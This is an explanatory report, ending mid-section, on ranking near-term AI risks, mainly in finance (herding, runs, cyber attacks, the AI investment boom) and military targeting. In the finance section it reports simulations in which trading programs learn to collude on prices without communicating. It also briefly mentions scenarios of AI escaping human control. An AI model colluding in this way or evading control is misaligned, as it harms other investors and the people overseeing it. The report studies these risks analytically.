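# How to rank near-term AI risks in finance, the military and other domains

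## What it means to rank AI risks

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm in many areas of life, and no government, regulator or charitable funder has the staff to work on all of them. Ranking AI risks means deciding which risks get money and attention first. Institutions already do this, mostly without calling it ranking, because every budget for an AI safety unit puts some harms ahead of others.

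Suppose a government has money for one new team of twenty people, which could work on AI in financial markets or in military decisions. Banks and funds use AI to trade, lend and watch for fraud, while officers use it to sort intelligence and recommend targets. The better choice depends on what the team would change, given what it is allowed to see, who already works on the problem, and how much of the danger comes from AI. A war can kill far more people than a market crash, but that alone doesn't settle the choice, because twenty people will not prevent all wars.

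### Hazards, pathways and added risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *hazard* as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Much writing on AI uses the two words interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. For example, a company that announces a model with a new ability to find software flaws has described a hazard but not yet a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating test scores as measures of danger, because a score doesn't show who would use the ability, against which target, or with what consequences.

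A *pathway* is the chain of events by which the use, failure or misuse of AI leads to a harm. A *domain* is the area of activity in which the harm occurs, such as finance, the military or public health. The same hazard can be part of pathways in several domains. Suppose a language model sometimes produces a fluent summary that misstates its source. At a bank, an analyst relies on the summary, the bank lends to a firm that cannot repay, and shareholders lose money. At a military headquarters, an officer relies on it and approves a strike on the wrong building, and people die. The flaw is the same in both cases, but the harms differ partly because of what specialists in natural disasters call exposure. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains exposure as the people, buildings and other assets that lie where a hazard can reach them. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough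 to rank finance against the military.

*Near-term* means within about five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), based on a 2025 survey of 272 experts, uses the same span, which is short enough for experts to reason from visible trends and long enough for AI to make a sudden jump. This cut-off gives more weight to harms that arrive abruptly than to those that build up slowly, such as a loss of skill among bank supervisors or military officers who rely on software.

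*Added risk* is the part of a risk that would not exist without AI. Banks collapsed and radar operators raised false alarms long before either field used AI. If the case for the military team counts the whole danger of nuclear war, it is inflated, because much of that danger would remain without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to isolate the added risk. The analyst estimates each step of a scenario as it would go without language models, using historical frequencies where they exist, then estimates the scenario again with the models and takes the difference. This method works less well for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because they have no AI-free version to subtract.

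The risk AI adds also has to be measured as an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that if deaths from heart attacks and shark attacks each rose by five per cent, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths. Similarly, AI might double some minor kind of payment fraud and slightly raise the chance of a nuclear exchange, and the percentages would not show which increase added more risk.

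Ranking AI risks also requires choosing a baseline. The usual technical term is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a model's release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This measure suits a company deciding about a single release better than it suits a government. If every developer compares its new model with the models already on sale, each release may seem to add almost no risk while the total keeps rising, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens to the frog in slowly heating water. A ranking of domains needs the world without AI as its baseline, even though that world gets harder to picture every year.

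The ranking depends mainly on five criteria. *Severity* is how much harm an event would do if it happened. *Probability* is how likely the event is within the period. *Reversibility* is how fully and quickly people can undo the harm, and how much money and effort that takes. *Tractability* is how much of the risk a given increase in effort would remove. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the risk receives now, relative to its size.

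### Most dangerous, most urgent, most worth the effort

People who disagree about AI priorities are often answering different questions. Some ask which risk is most dangerous, meaning which would do the most harm, weighted by its probability, if nobody did anything more about it. Others ask which is most urgent, meaning where delay would do the most harm, either because people are already suffering or because it will soon be too late to prevent the harm. A budget officer needs to know where one more unit of effort would do the most good.

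The answers can diverge widely, as in an imaginary country facing three AI risks. Its armed forces plan to connect an AI system to their nuclear warning network, but installation is years away and the defence ministry lets no outsiders see the project. Criminals clone voices every day to trick bank customers into making transfers, and the banks already run large fraud departments. Finally, most of the country's mid-sized banks have bought the same AI model to manage their investments, so they may all try to sell in the same bad week, and no official has yet listed who uses it.

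The warning system is the most dangerous of these, since its failure could start a nuclear war, and the voice fraud is the least. The order reverses for urgency, because the fraud is taking people's savings today, while the warning system has not been built. A new team would achieve most by working on the shared investment model, because a few months of asking banks which supplier they use would expose a weakness that nobody is watching. It would achieve least on the warning system, because it cannot see the project and so can do almost nothing about it. If the contract were due for signature next month and the ministry let the team review the design, the warning system could then rank first on all three counts, even though the technology and the war it might cause would be the same.

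Real assessments show some of the same divergence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates the harm a risk does now from the harm it could do, so it classes a risk that already does widespread damage differently from one that does little damage now but could do grave damage. Present damage is the more visible part of urgency, but it can mislead, because an irreversible harm has to be dealt with before there are any victims.

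Saeri and colleagues asked experts to each pick their three top concerns, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth. It ranked twentieth in the experts' severity ratings. Part of the gap may come from the method, because everyone voted on concerns while only people with relevant knowledge rated the severity of a given risk. Even so, experts' top concerns are a poor guide to which risks would do the most damage. Neither ranking would settle the government's choice, because the survey did not cover how hard each risk is to reduce.

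*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers a more useful measure for that: the good that one extra person or dollar would do, estimated from a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. Its example of ageing shows why size is not enough. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent the physical causes. Both facts favour funding that research, but many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours allows that the scale and neglectedness might still outweigh the difficulty.

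The government with twenty salaries to spend should therefore rank by the value of extra effort, but the other two orderings are still useful. How dangerous a risk is matters a great deal when a legislature is considering a ban on some use of AI, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk which looks catastrophic and almost impossible to mitigate may call for restrictions on deployment. Urgency matters once the team exists and has to decide which risk to work on first.

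### The answer depends on who asks

A central bank can lend to other banks in a panic, and many central banks also supervise banks and can require them to disclose which AI systems they run. It has no say over how an army chooses targets. A defence ministry decides what its own forces buy and when an officer must approve a strike, but it cannot inspect a hedge fund. A philanthropic funder cannot compel anyone, but it can pay for work that no ministry wants to take on and support people in several countries at once. A researcher mainly has time and training in a particular field.

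These differences change the ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. Saeri and colleagues break responsibility for a risk into capability (the skills and resources to address it), obligation (how far an actor ought to take the lead) and causal influence (how far the actor contributes to the harm). A central bank with a legal duty to protect financial stability has a strong obligation to address AI risks in finance, but almost no capability to address those involving missiles. If its economists became convinced that military AI is the greater danger, that would barely help them decide where to send the bank's examiners.

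For individuals, 80,000 Hours adds a bonus for personal fit, arguing that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. That figure is rough, but if it is even partly right, an economist who has spent ten years studying market crashes should probably keep working on financial risks unless the case for switching to military ones is overwhelming.

The government in the opening example oversees both ministries and can move money between them, so it is one of the few bodies that can act on the comparison. Once it decides where to place the team, however, it has to work within the host institution's limits. A military AI team without security clearances, for example, would have to rely on public information.

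A ranking also depends on values. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by the effects on future generations and tells readers who hold other values to substitute their own measure. A finance ministry that counts only losses to its own citizens within five years could reason correctly from the same evidence and rank the risks differently.

### Why domains are awkward units

A single attack can fall under both finance and the military, which have so far appeared as separate domains. Suppose a state uses AI to break into a large bank in a rival country and corrupt the bank's records of who owns what. Three of the rival country's institutions would describe the attack differently, and all would be correct. The cyber security agency would see a cyber attack. The central bank would see a threat to the financial system, because customers who cannot trust their balances will try to withdraw them. The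 defence ministry would see a hostile act by a foreign power, and perhaps the start of a conflict.

If each agency enters the full damage in its own list and a cabinet office adds up the lists, the office counts the danger three times. Undercounting is just as easy. The cyber agency may record only the cost of repairing the computers, the central bank only the withdrawals, and the defence ministry only the chance of retaliation. Each entry then looks modest, and the attack may rank below a smaller risk that falls within a single agency's remit.

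Published lists of AI risks do not remove the difficulty. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) now lists 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Neither finance nor the military is a subdomain. Cyber attacks share a subdomain with weapons, and fraud is in another, so the attack on the bank would probably be grouped with bioweapons rather than with other bank losses. That is a reasonable way to sort risks by type, but it does not give the government its answer. The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the same 24 categories and treated finance and national security as sectors that the risks affect. This fits the attack on the bank better because it separates the type of risk from the sector it harms.

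The terms are also confusing, because two lists can use the same word for different risks. Slattery and colleagues found "privacy" used both for a model that leaks personal details from its training data and for freedom from government surveillance.

The ranking also depends on where the boundaries of each domain are drawn, which advocates can exploit. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Fighting malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it. But broad domains score higher on danger, since including more harms can only raise the total. Somebody who wants the military team funded can therefore cite all of military AI to show how much is at stake, then a single cheap safeguard for nuclear warning systems to show what twenty people could achieve. Each claim may be sound, but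 together they describe a problem that does not exist, as large as the whole domain and as easy to fix as its easiest part. Somebody who wants finance funded could argue the same way.

The remedy is to draw the boundary once, keep it for every criterion, and compare pathways before domains. The attack on the bank then becomes one entry, with one estimate of the total harm and a note of the three domains it affects. Organisations that keep a risk register, a record of all risks with their priorities and plans, also name an owner for each risk, which stops three agencies from each assuming that another is handling it. Some overlap remains. Reliable backup records at the bank would help against a hostile state, a criminal gang and a faulty AI system, so analysts who score each pathway separately will undervalue the backups unless they add the gains together. Domains are still useful as headings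 because budgets and legal powers are organised by domain.

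## How AI could damage the financial system

Most losses in finance don't spread far. When a fund makes bad bets, for example, its investors lose money and few other people notice. *Systemic risk* is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the system stops providing essential services, such as making payments, lending to firms and keeping savings safe. To judge what AI adds to that risk, it helps to know how trouble spreads without AI.

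### Leverage, liquidity and runs

*Leverage* is using borrowed money to buy assets. Suppose a hedge fund, a private investment fund that often borrows heavily, takes £10 million of its investors' money, borrows £90 million and buys shares worth £100 million. If the shares fall by 5 per cent, the fund still owes £90 million and has only £5 million of its own left. Its lender will want it to return to holding £10 of shares for each £1 of its own money. To do that, the fund has to sell £45 million of shares, almost half of what it holds.

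*Liquidity* is how easily an owner can sell an asset for cash without accepting a much lower price. Shares in a large company are usually liquid because many people want to buy them. But when many leveraged funds have to sell at once, there are few buyers, so each sale lowers the price, which forces more funds to sell.

A *run* happens when people withdraw money because they expect others to. A bank lends deposits out for years as mortgages but promises depositors their money on demand, a promise it can keep only while most of them don't ask. Even a depositor who believes the bank is sound may have good reason to withdraw if she thinks the others are about to, because the last to withdraw may get nothing. Investment funds that hold hard-to-sell assets can suffer runs in the same way.

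In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) describe how abruptly financial firms change their behaviour under stress. In normal times, a firm maximises profit while avoiding bankruptcy. Once bankruptcy looks possible, it puts survival first, hoarding cash and selling whatever isn't safe, which hurts the firms it trades with. They attribute crises since 1763 to the same weaknesses: too much leverage, a scramble for liquidity, and opacity, meaning nobody can see who owes what to whom.

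### Firms that share models and data

Suppose dozens of asset managers judge the risk of corporate bonds using AI systems that have similar designs and take in the same data. When bad news arrives about one industry, all the systems mark down the same bonds within the hour, and each firm decides to sell. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the firms that would normally have read the news differently and bought the bonds now want to sell too. The price falls further than the news justifies, and lenders demand cash from leveraged funds, which are then forced to sell.

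Danielsson and Uthemann call this shared view of risk a "risk monoculture". They expect it partly because a few vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, sell standard data to much of the industry. Another reason is that only the largest banks can afford to build their own AI, so mid-sized firms have to buy from a limited number of suppliers. Leitner, Singh and colleagues pointed out in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 article for the European Central Bank (ECB), that wide adoption could make firms herd and markets move together.

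The conditions for this pathway are only partly in place. Nearly nine in ten of the larger euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, which covers a speech by ECB president Christine Lagarde. But a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise documents adds little to the danger. In a 2026 survey Lagarde cited, only 5 per cent of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. That figure probably understates the exposure, because people who take similar advice from similar systems can also herd. Still, the near-term risk depends heavily on how fast that share grows.

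### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a run

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada use a game-theoretic model, in which each trader's best choice depends on what the others choose. There are many traders, of whom a fraction *μ* are AI systems and the rest are human. After a shock, each trader either runs (sells up or withdraws funding) or stays. A crisis occurs when the share of traders who run, *a*, reaches the strength of the financial system, *θ*. For example, a system with strength 0.3 collapses if 30 per cent of traders run.

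Staying costs *c*, for instance the interest on a position, and brings in a larger sum *b* if no crisis comes.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −*c* | *b* − *c* |

No trader knows *θ* exactly. Each gets a private estimate with some error in it, and runs if the estimate falls below a cut-off. A trader whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off has no idea whether most others got higher or lower estimates, so she treats every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That makes the chance of no crisis equal to *θ*. Staying is then worth *bθ* − *c* to her, and she is indifferent when that equals zero, which gives the crisis threshold:

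*θ** = *c*/*b*

For example, if *c* = 4 and *b* = 10, the threshold is 0.4, and any weaker system suffers a run. A system with strength 0.3 would have survived if everybody had stayed calm, so it fails because people expect others to run.

Danielsson and Uthemann then model three ways AI could change this game. One is better information. If AI reduces the error in traders' private estimates, the threshold stays at 0.4, but traders near it stop disagreeing, so everyone runs below 0.4 and no one runs above it. False alarms become rarer, but the runs that do happen are complete, which is the main reason crises become more severe in the model.

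When traders share a public signal that is precise enough compared with their private estimates, the same financial system can end up either calm or in crisis, and a piece of shared news can push it into either state. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems give more weight to shared signals because they have similar designs and training data, and that even a small amount of coordinated misinformation could then set off a run.

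Speed is the only mechanism that moves the threshold itself. Suppose a human who tries to get out succeeds with probability *p*, because prices move before the order goes through, while an AI system always succeeds. The threshold becomes:

*θ** = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

With *p* = 0.5 and the same costs as before, the threshold is 0.2 when all traders are human, 0.3 when half are AI systems, and 0.4 when all are. A financial system with strength 0.25 therefore survives if all its traders are human but collapses once half are AI systems. Slow traders inadvertently protect the financial system because the money they fail to withdraw stays in it.

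The paper supports some of its predictions better than others. Its model is a game played once that does not represent time, so the claim that crises could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks rests on a separate argument about trading speed. The mechanisms can also have opposing effects. By themselves, more precise private estimates make a shared signal less likely to decide the outcome, so the result depends on whether firms use AI to find their own information or to process the same feed as everyone else. Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate *p*, *μ* or the strength of any real financial system, so their model gives good reason to expect AI to make runs more complete and some systems more fragile, but cannot show by how much.

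It also assumes that AI systems choose rationally. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, examines how two kinds of AI actually behave in a simulated investment fund, where each AI investor decided whether to cash in its shares. Some investors were Q-learning programs, which try actions repeatedly and come to favour those that paid off. Others were large language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation.

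All the Q-learning investors cashed in, even when the economy was strong and they had no reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after one bad result and so never finds out that it is usually safe. The language models never cashed in under strong conditions, but in middling conditions they failed to coordinate and became hard to predict.

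These results on herding are mixed. Simple learning programs pulled out in conditions where a rational trader would have stayed, so the model may be too optimistic on that point. The language models did not move as a herd, although they are the newer technology and prompted much of the recent worry. A stylised game with a single fund is weak evidence about markets, but it suggests that supervisors need to know what kind of AI a firm uses, as well as whether it uses any.

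### Trading programs in a falling market

Automated trading can also speed up a fall that began for some other reason. The best-known precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to US market regulators, a fund company started a program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts tied to an index of large US companies. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the slide, and the index regained most of the loss before the close.

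Danielsson and Uthemann cite research that found high-frequency programs contributed to the crash when they all stopped providing liquidity at once. The episode is good evidence that automated selling can happen too fast for people to supervise, but weak evidence that it can do lasting damage, because prices recovered before losses could spread to lenders and borrowers. The episode also involved nothing like today's AI.

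High-frequency trading programs usually have a narrow objective in one security or a few related ones. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that newer AI systems can work across many markets, adapt to other traders and learn to exploit weaknesses in those traders' programs. Trading halts have contained high-frequency trading fairly well, but an adaptive system might anticipate a halt and sell before it, or move to a market that is still open. This is a reasoned conjecture that no crash has yet supported.

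Trading rules much simpler than AI already amplify price moves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes exchange-traded funds that use leverage to multiply an index's daily return. To keep the multiple constant, these funds have to buy more shares each day after prices rise and sell after they fall. In the United States they hold about $200 billion, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds. An analyst who blames AI for every automated sell-off would wrongly include sales by these funds, which follow a fixed rule.

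Trading programs might also learn to collude, keeping prices away from the competitive level to share a larger profit. People who collude usually have to talk to each other, and investigators can look for the messages. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs reached collusive prices just by observing prices in a simulated market.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which several well-informed traders were Q-learning programs. Without any agreement or communication, the programs earned more than they would have under competition. In some markets, they learned to punish aggressive trading, which they detected from the price. In others, they all became too cautious because early losses discouraged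 them from trading aggressively, much like the learners in the fund experiment. Lagarde has also cited simulated-market research in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating.

Collusion of this kind takes money from other investors and makes prices less informative, but it would not normally cause a crisis. It is a systemic risk only if it also leaves markets with less liquidity when a shock comes. A regulator mainly concerned with systemic collapse should rank it well below herding, though one responsible for fair markets might reasonably rank it above herding.

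### Calm days and bad days

AI could also make markets steadier. Danielsson and Uthemann think it probably will on most days, because AI traders can absorb minor shocks, and they cite evidence that algorithmic trading improves liquidity in normal conditions. The fund experiment is consistent with this, since the language models didn't panic while conditions were good.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to bring smaller daily market swings but more extreme events. AI learns from past data, but each crisis has its own mechanism and governments improvise a different response each time, so the systems are likely to be least reliable when decisions matter most. A long calm makes this worse, because firms trust the system with bigger decisions after each good month. If the system also underestimates risk, and so lets clients borrow more against their holdings, leverage builds up just as it becomes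 more dangerous.

A defender of AI trading could reply that some crises begin as small shocks, so a market that absorbs more small shocks should have fewer crises. This argument is reasonable, and neither the model nor the simulations settle it. Supervisors should not take lower daily volatility as proof of safety, because both defenders and critics of AI trading predict it.

### An attack or failure at a shared supplier

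The pathways so far involve AI making financial decisions. Attackers could also use AI against banks, whether or not the banks use AI themselves. Suppose forty banks rent payment software from one company. Criminals or a hostile state use AI to find a flaw in the software, write code to exploit it and break in before the company fixes it. Payments stop at all forty banks. Customers cannot tell whether their bank is offline or out of money, false rumours spread, and people start moving their savings to banks that seem safer.

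In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that severe incidents could set off bank runs. Its scenarios include a gradual loss of confidence in smaller institutions and coordinated attacks on the systems that settle payments, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026).

The same disruption can happen without an attacker. AI now finds software flaws quickly, and each serious flaw needs a *patch*, a change to the software that somebody must write, test and install. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England. A bank installing many more patches in less time will sometimes install a faulty one, and so will its suppliers. The Bank of England expects this strain on firms whether or not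 attackers gain an advantage.

The Bank of England sets out three scenarios for the wider danger to the financial system. In the best case, defenders find and fix security flaws faster than attackers can use them, and the result is mostly extra work and some outages. In the intermediate case, large banks protect themselves, but an attack or even a precautionary shutdown at a smaller shared supplier disrupts many firms at once. In the worst case, AI improves quickly, malicious users get hold of it, and unfixed flaws build up until attackers can hit several banks and suppliers together. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how soon it spreads to malicious users and how quickly firms adapt. The Bank doesn't estimate the probability of any scenario or the economic loss.

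Recent experience best supports the intermediate case. Between the start of 2025 and September 2026, about one fifth of major cyber incidents at euro area banks began at outside suppliers, while malicious acts made up a relatively small share and mostly did little damage. These ECB figures, reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), cover a period when the most capable models were new or unavailable to most attackers, so they are better evidence of where banks are fragile than of how often attacks will succeed. The record also does not favour leaving suppliers altogether, since the ECB notes that large providers often have early access to powerful AI and the expertise to defend themselves with it.

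AI companies are becoming shared suppliers too. In June 2026, European users abruptly lost access to two advanced models after a US export-control order covering both led the provider to suspend them. The general-use model returned weeks later, but the other stayed limited to organisations that the US government had vetted, according to The Brussels Times's report on Lagarde's speech. If banks come to depend on such a model to find and fix flaws, a decision in another country could suddenly remove part of their defences.

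Financial firms were worried about cyberattacks well before the latest AI models appeared. In a Bank of England survey taken before their release, in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent of respondents put cyberattack among their top five risks to the UK financial system. Most of that concern is part of the baseline against which any risk added by these models should be measured.

### The debt-financed AI boom

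AI could also contribute to a crisis if it earns less than investors expect. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. Since the index accounts for about half the value of the world's stock markets, AI companies account for roughly a quarter of the world total. Their share prices are based on investors' expectations of strong profits for years ahead, and those profits depend on data centres the companies have yet to build and customers they have yet to sign up.

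Until 2025 the largest companies could pay for much of this construction from their earnings, but they now borrow heavily. The Bank of England reports that the five biggest builders of AI data centres (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) owed only 3 per cent of the outstanding debt of highly rated US companies at the end of 2025, but issued more than 15 per cent of the new debt in the first months of 2026. Analysts' forecasts of what the five will spend in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in about half a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that the share of private credit (lending outside the public markets) going to AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

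Some of the financing is circular. A chip maker invests in an AI laboratory, which promises to buy the chip maker's products, and the purchases then look like independent demand. Companies also borrow through separate legal entities that don't appear on their balance sheets, so lenders find it harder to see how much each company owes. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but the data centres that back it could become outdated sooner if they cannot house the latest chips.

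A crash might start with a run of poor results, or with evidence that customers will pay less for AI than investors assumed. Share prices fall, and hedge funds have to sell shares they hold with money borrowed from banks. This borrowing has grown by about 40 per cent in a year. Lenders ask for much higher interest to refinance AI companies' debts, and some of these companies cancel data centres, which cuts their suppliers' income. Investors in other funds ask for their money back, and those funds sell whatever they can, including government bonds. By then, firms with no connection to AI are also paying more to borrow.

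The Bank of England has modelled a hypothetical scenario of this kind, in which US shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay above government rates rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs account for about half the damage and falling share prices for about 36 per cent.

The 2.2-point figure comes from a scenario, not a forecast. UK banks have already come through official stress tests that assumed worse economic conditions, and the Bank of England thinks a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. But the scenario assumes that government bond markets keep working. If leveraged funds had to sell bonds in a rush and those markets froze, the damage could be considerably greater.

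There have been small warnings since. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports that the ECB cited the recent collapse of a US hedge fund as an example of how leveraged bets on AI can fail. In November, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said a market correction after the US midterm elections was a reminder to be cautious about AI valuations, according to Europa Press' *El BCE avisa de riesgos para la estabilidad financiera*. Neither event became a systemic crisis, but they show that the weak points are real, and perhaps that the system can take moderate losses.

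### What the authorities warned of in 2026

Financial authorities discuss both the crash and the cyberattack. The Bank of England's July report covers both at length. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, wrote to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 countries. The FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026) does not rank the two risks. It begins with the danger of a disorderly fall in markets that spreads across borders, then adds that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence throughout the financial system.

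The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, covers stretched valuations, rising debt, circular financing and dependence on a small cluster of suppliers. The ECB judges that euro area banks are well able to absorb shocks and not materially exposed directly to a fall in AI assets, but it warns that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks. A year earlier it had mainly worried about share prices and a sudden change of mood, Vujčić said in a speech covered by Bentzien in *Vujcic*, and it has since added debt, concentration, faster adoption and cyberattacks to its concerns.

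Agreement among several authorities is weaker evidence than it looks, because these warnings come from a small circle of people who share much of the same information. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, and Lagarde chairs the ESRB as well as leading the ECB. Supervisors also have reason to warn early, because the public forgives a false alarm more easily than a missed crisis. Their reports are most useful for understanding how a crisis might spread and are little help in estimating how likely one is.

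### How much of this is AI risk

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that AI only amplifies old weaknesses, so governments should limit borrowing and require bigger cash reserves, as they would have done anyway, without regulating AI itself. Danielsson and Uthemann partly agree, since they conclude that AI does damage through leverage, liquidity stress and opacity.

AI adds risk if it makes financial crises more likely or more severe, even if it never starts one by itself. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious crisis is 4 per cent without AI and 5 per cent with it. The sceptic is right that an analyst can't blame AI for all the damage from a crisis, but AI is responsible for the extra percentage point and for any extra damage in crises that would have happened anyway. AI also creates some new weaknesses. For example, a bank that relies on a foreign AI model for its cyber defences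 could lose them to a foreign export order. The Bank of England expects AI to create vulnerabilities as well as trigger existing ones. The sceptic's argument still matters for remedies, because a well-capitalised bank is safer against a run whether or not AI drives it.

It is harder to say whether a fall in AI share prices belongs in the category. It passes one test, because the boom would not exist without AI. Some of the money might have gone into a different boom, but AI surely adds much of the danger. A fall in share prices fits less well with the idea of a pathway as harm from the use, failure or misuse of AI. AI shares could collapse because customers pay less than investors had hoped, even if every model works as its makers intended.

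Whether to include the boom makes a large difference to the size of the category. In a UK economy of roughly £3 trillion, a 2.2 per cent loss of output is about £66 billion. The Bank of England offers no comparable figure for its cyber scenarios, and Danielsson and Uthemann offer none for runs. A finance ministry that includes the boom therefore gets a large, official-looking number that covers only the boom. If it leaves the boom out, the category has no headline estimate and may wrongly look negligible beside the military.

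The skills needed are different too. A specialist who tests AI models could help a bank check whether its trading systems herd, but could contribute little on the debts of data-centre companies, which are a job for ordinary bank supervisors. So it makes sense to give the boom its own entry and to state the total for finance with and without it. Anyone arguing for a new AI safety team should use the total without it, unless the team would work on the debt.

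Adding the worst cases together would also exaggerate the danger, because they partly depend on opposite futures. Shares crash if AI disappoints, while the worst cyber scenario requires AI to improve fast. However, models that were both cheap and very capable could lead to both, by ruining the companies that borrowed to build expensive models and by putting the same capabilities within reach of many more attackers. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) lists competition from cheaper models among the ECB's reasons for doubting current valuations.

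## How military AI could cause large-scale harm

Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from paperwork to steering drones, but four uses matter most for large-scale harm, and public debate often fails to distinguish them. First, a *decision-support system* analyses information and recommends actions, such as which buildings to bomb, to a person who formally decides. Second, an *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Third, a president could ask an AI system what to do next in an international crisis. Fourth, engineers could build AI into *nuclear command and control*, the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to warn of a nuclear attack and to authorise and use its own nuclear weapons.

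We can learn little about one of these uses from evidence about another. Software that picks the wrong house in a besieged city doesn't make nuclear war likely, and a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches doesn't restrict the use of drones. Targeting mistakes cause large-scale harm mainly by adding up over thousands of strikes, whereas a single failure in nuclear warning could be enough.

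### Choosing targets faster

Suppose a targeting program combines phone records, drone video and maps to list buildings that enemy fighters seem to use. One of the maps is five years old, so the program lists a clinic as a barracks. The officer who approves the list must check sixty buildings before evening. She sees a short summary and a high score, finds nothing that contradicts them, and approves the strike.

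Speed can increase harm even if the software is more accurate than the staff it replaces. For example, a headquarters that picks ten targets a day without AI and gets 10 per cent of them wrong would make one mistaken strike a day. If AI cut the error rate to 4 per cent but the headquarters picked a hundred targets a day, it would make four. Supporters who cited the lower error rate and critics who cited the larger number of mistakes would both be right. If the headquarters had kept to ten targets and spent the time it saved on checking, mistakes would have fallen to about two every five days.

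Better targeting therefore protects civilians only if commanders don't use the extra capacity to strike more often. Faster strikes could also save lives by ending a war sooner, but that depends on how the enemy responds, which better software can't determine.

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The usual defence is that a person still approves every strike, but the value of that check depends largely on how people treat a computer's advice. They can trust it too readily, which psychologists call *automation bias*, or dismiss it too readily, which they call *algorithm aversion*.

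Most public concern has been about automation bias, but some newer evidence suggests the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. The security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a study of military decision support that found strong evidence of this aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). When the system explained its recommendations, people were less averse to them and weighed them more thoughtfully.

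This weakens the common picture of officers who approve whatever appears on the screen but doesn't refute it, because people in an experiment have not been awake for two days and don't have sixty more buildings to check. Aversion can also lead to deaths. If the program had correctly identified the clinic, an officer who distrusted it might have bombed the building anyway.

The results of these experiments may also depend on who takes part. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, which rested partly on the assumption that members of the public would identify targets much as officials do. A later study at West Point, the US Army's academy, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It was designed to test whether the pressure of battle would make soldiers more likely to trust faulty recommendations. Defense One (2026) reported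 that the cadets' AI knowledge scores were nearly twice as high as the public's. Training may change how officers use these systems, so requiring a person to approve every strike is a safeguard whose strength varies with the person, the interface and the workload.

Decision support has also moved beyond lists of targets. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, the US military used an AI system to draft courses of action, the alternative plans that staff officers put before a commander. An error in a plan is harder to spot than a wrong building on a target list. A commander who compares three drafts may never learn that the software left out a fourth that would have avoided the fight.

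### Weapons that need no further approval

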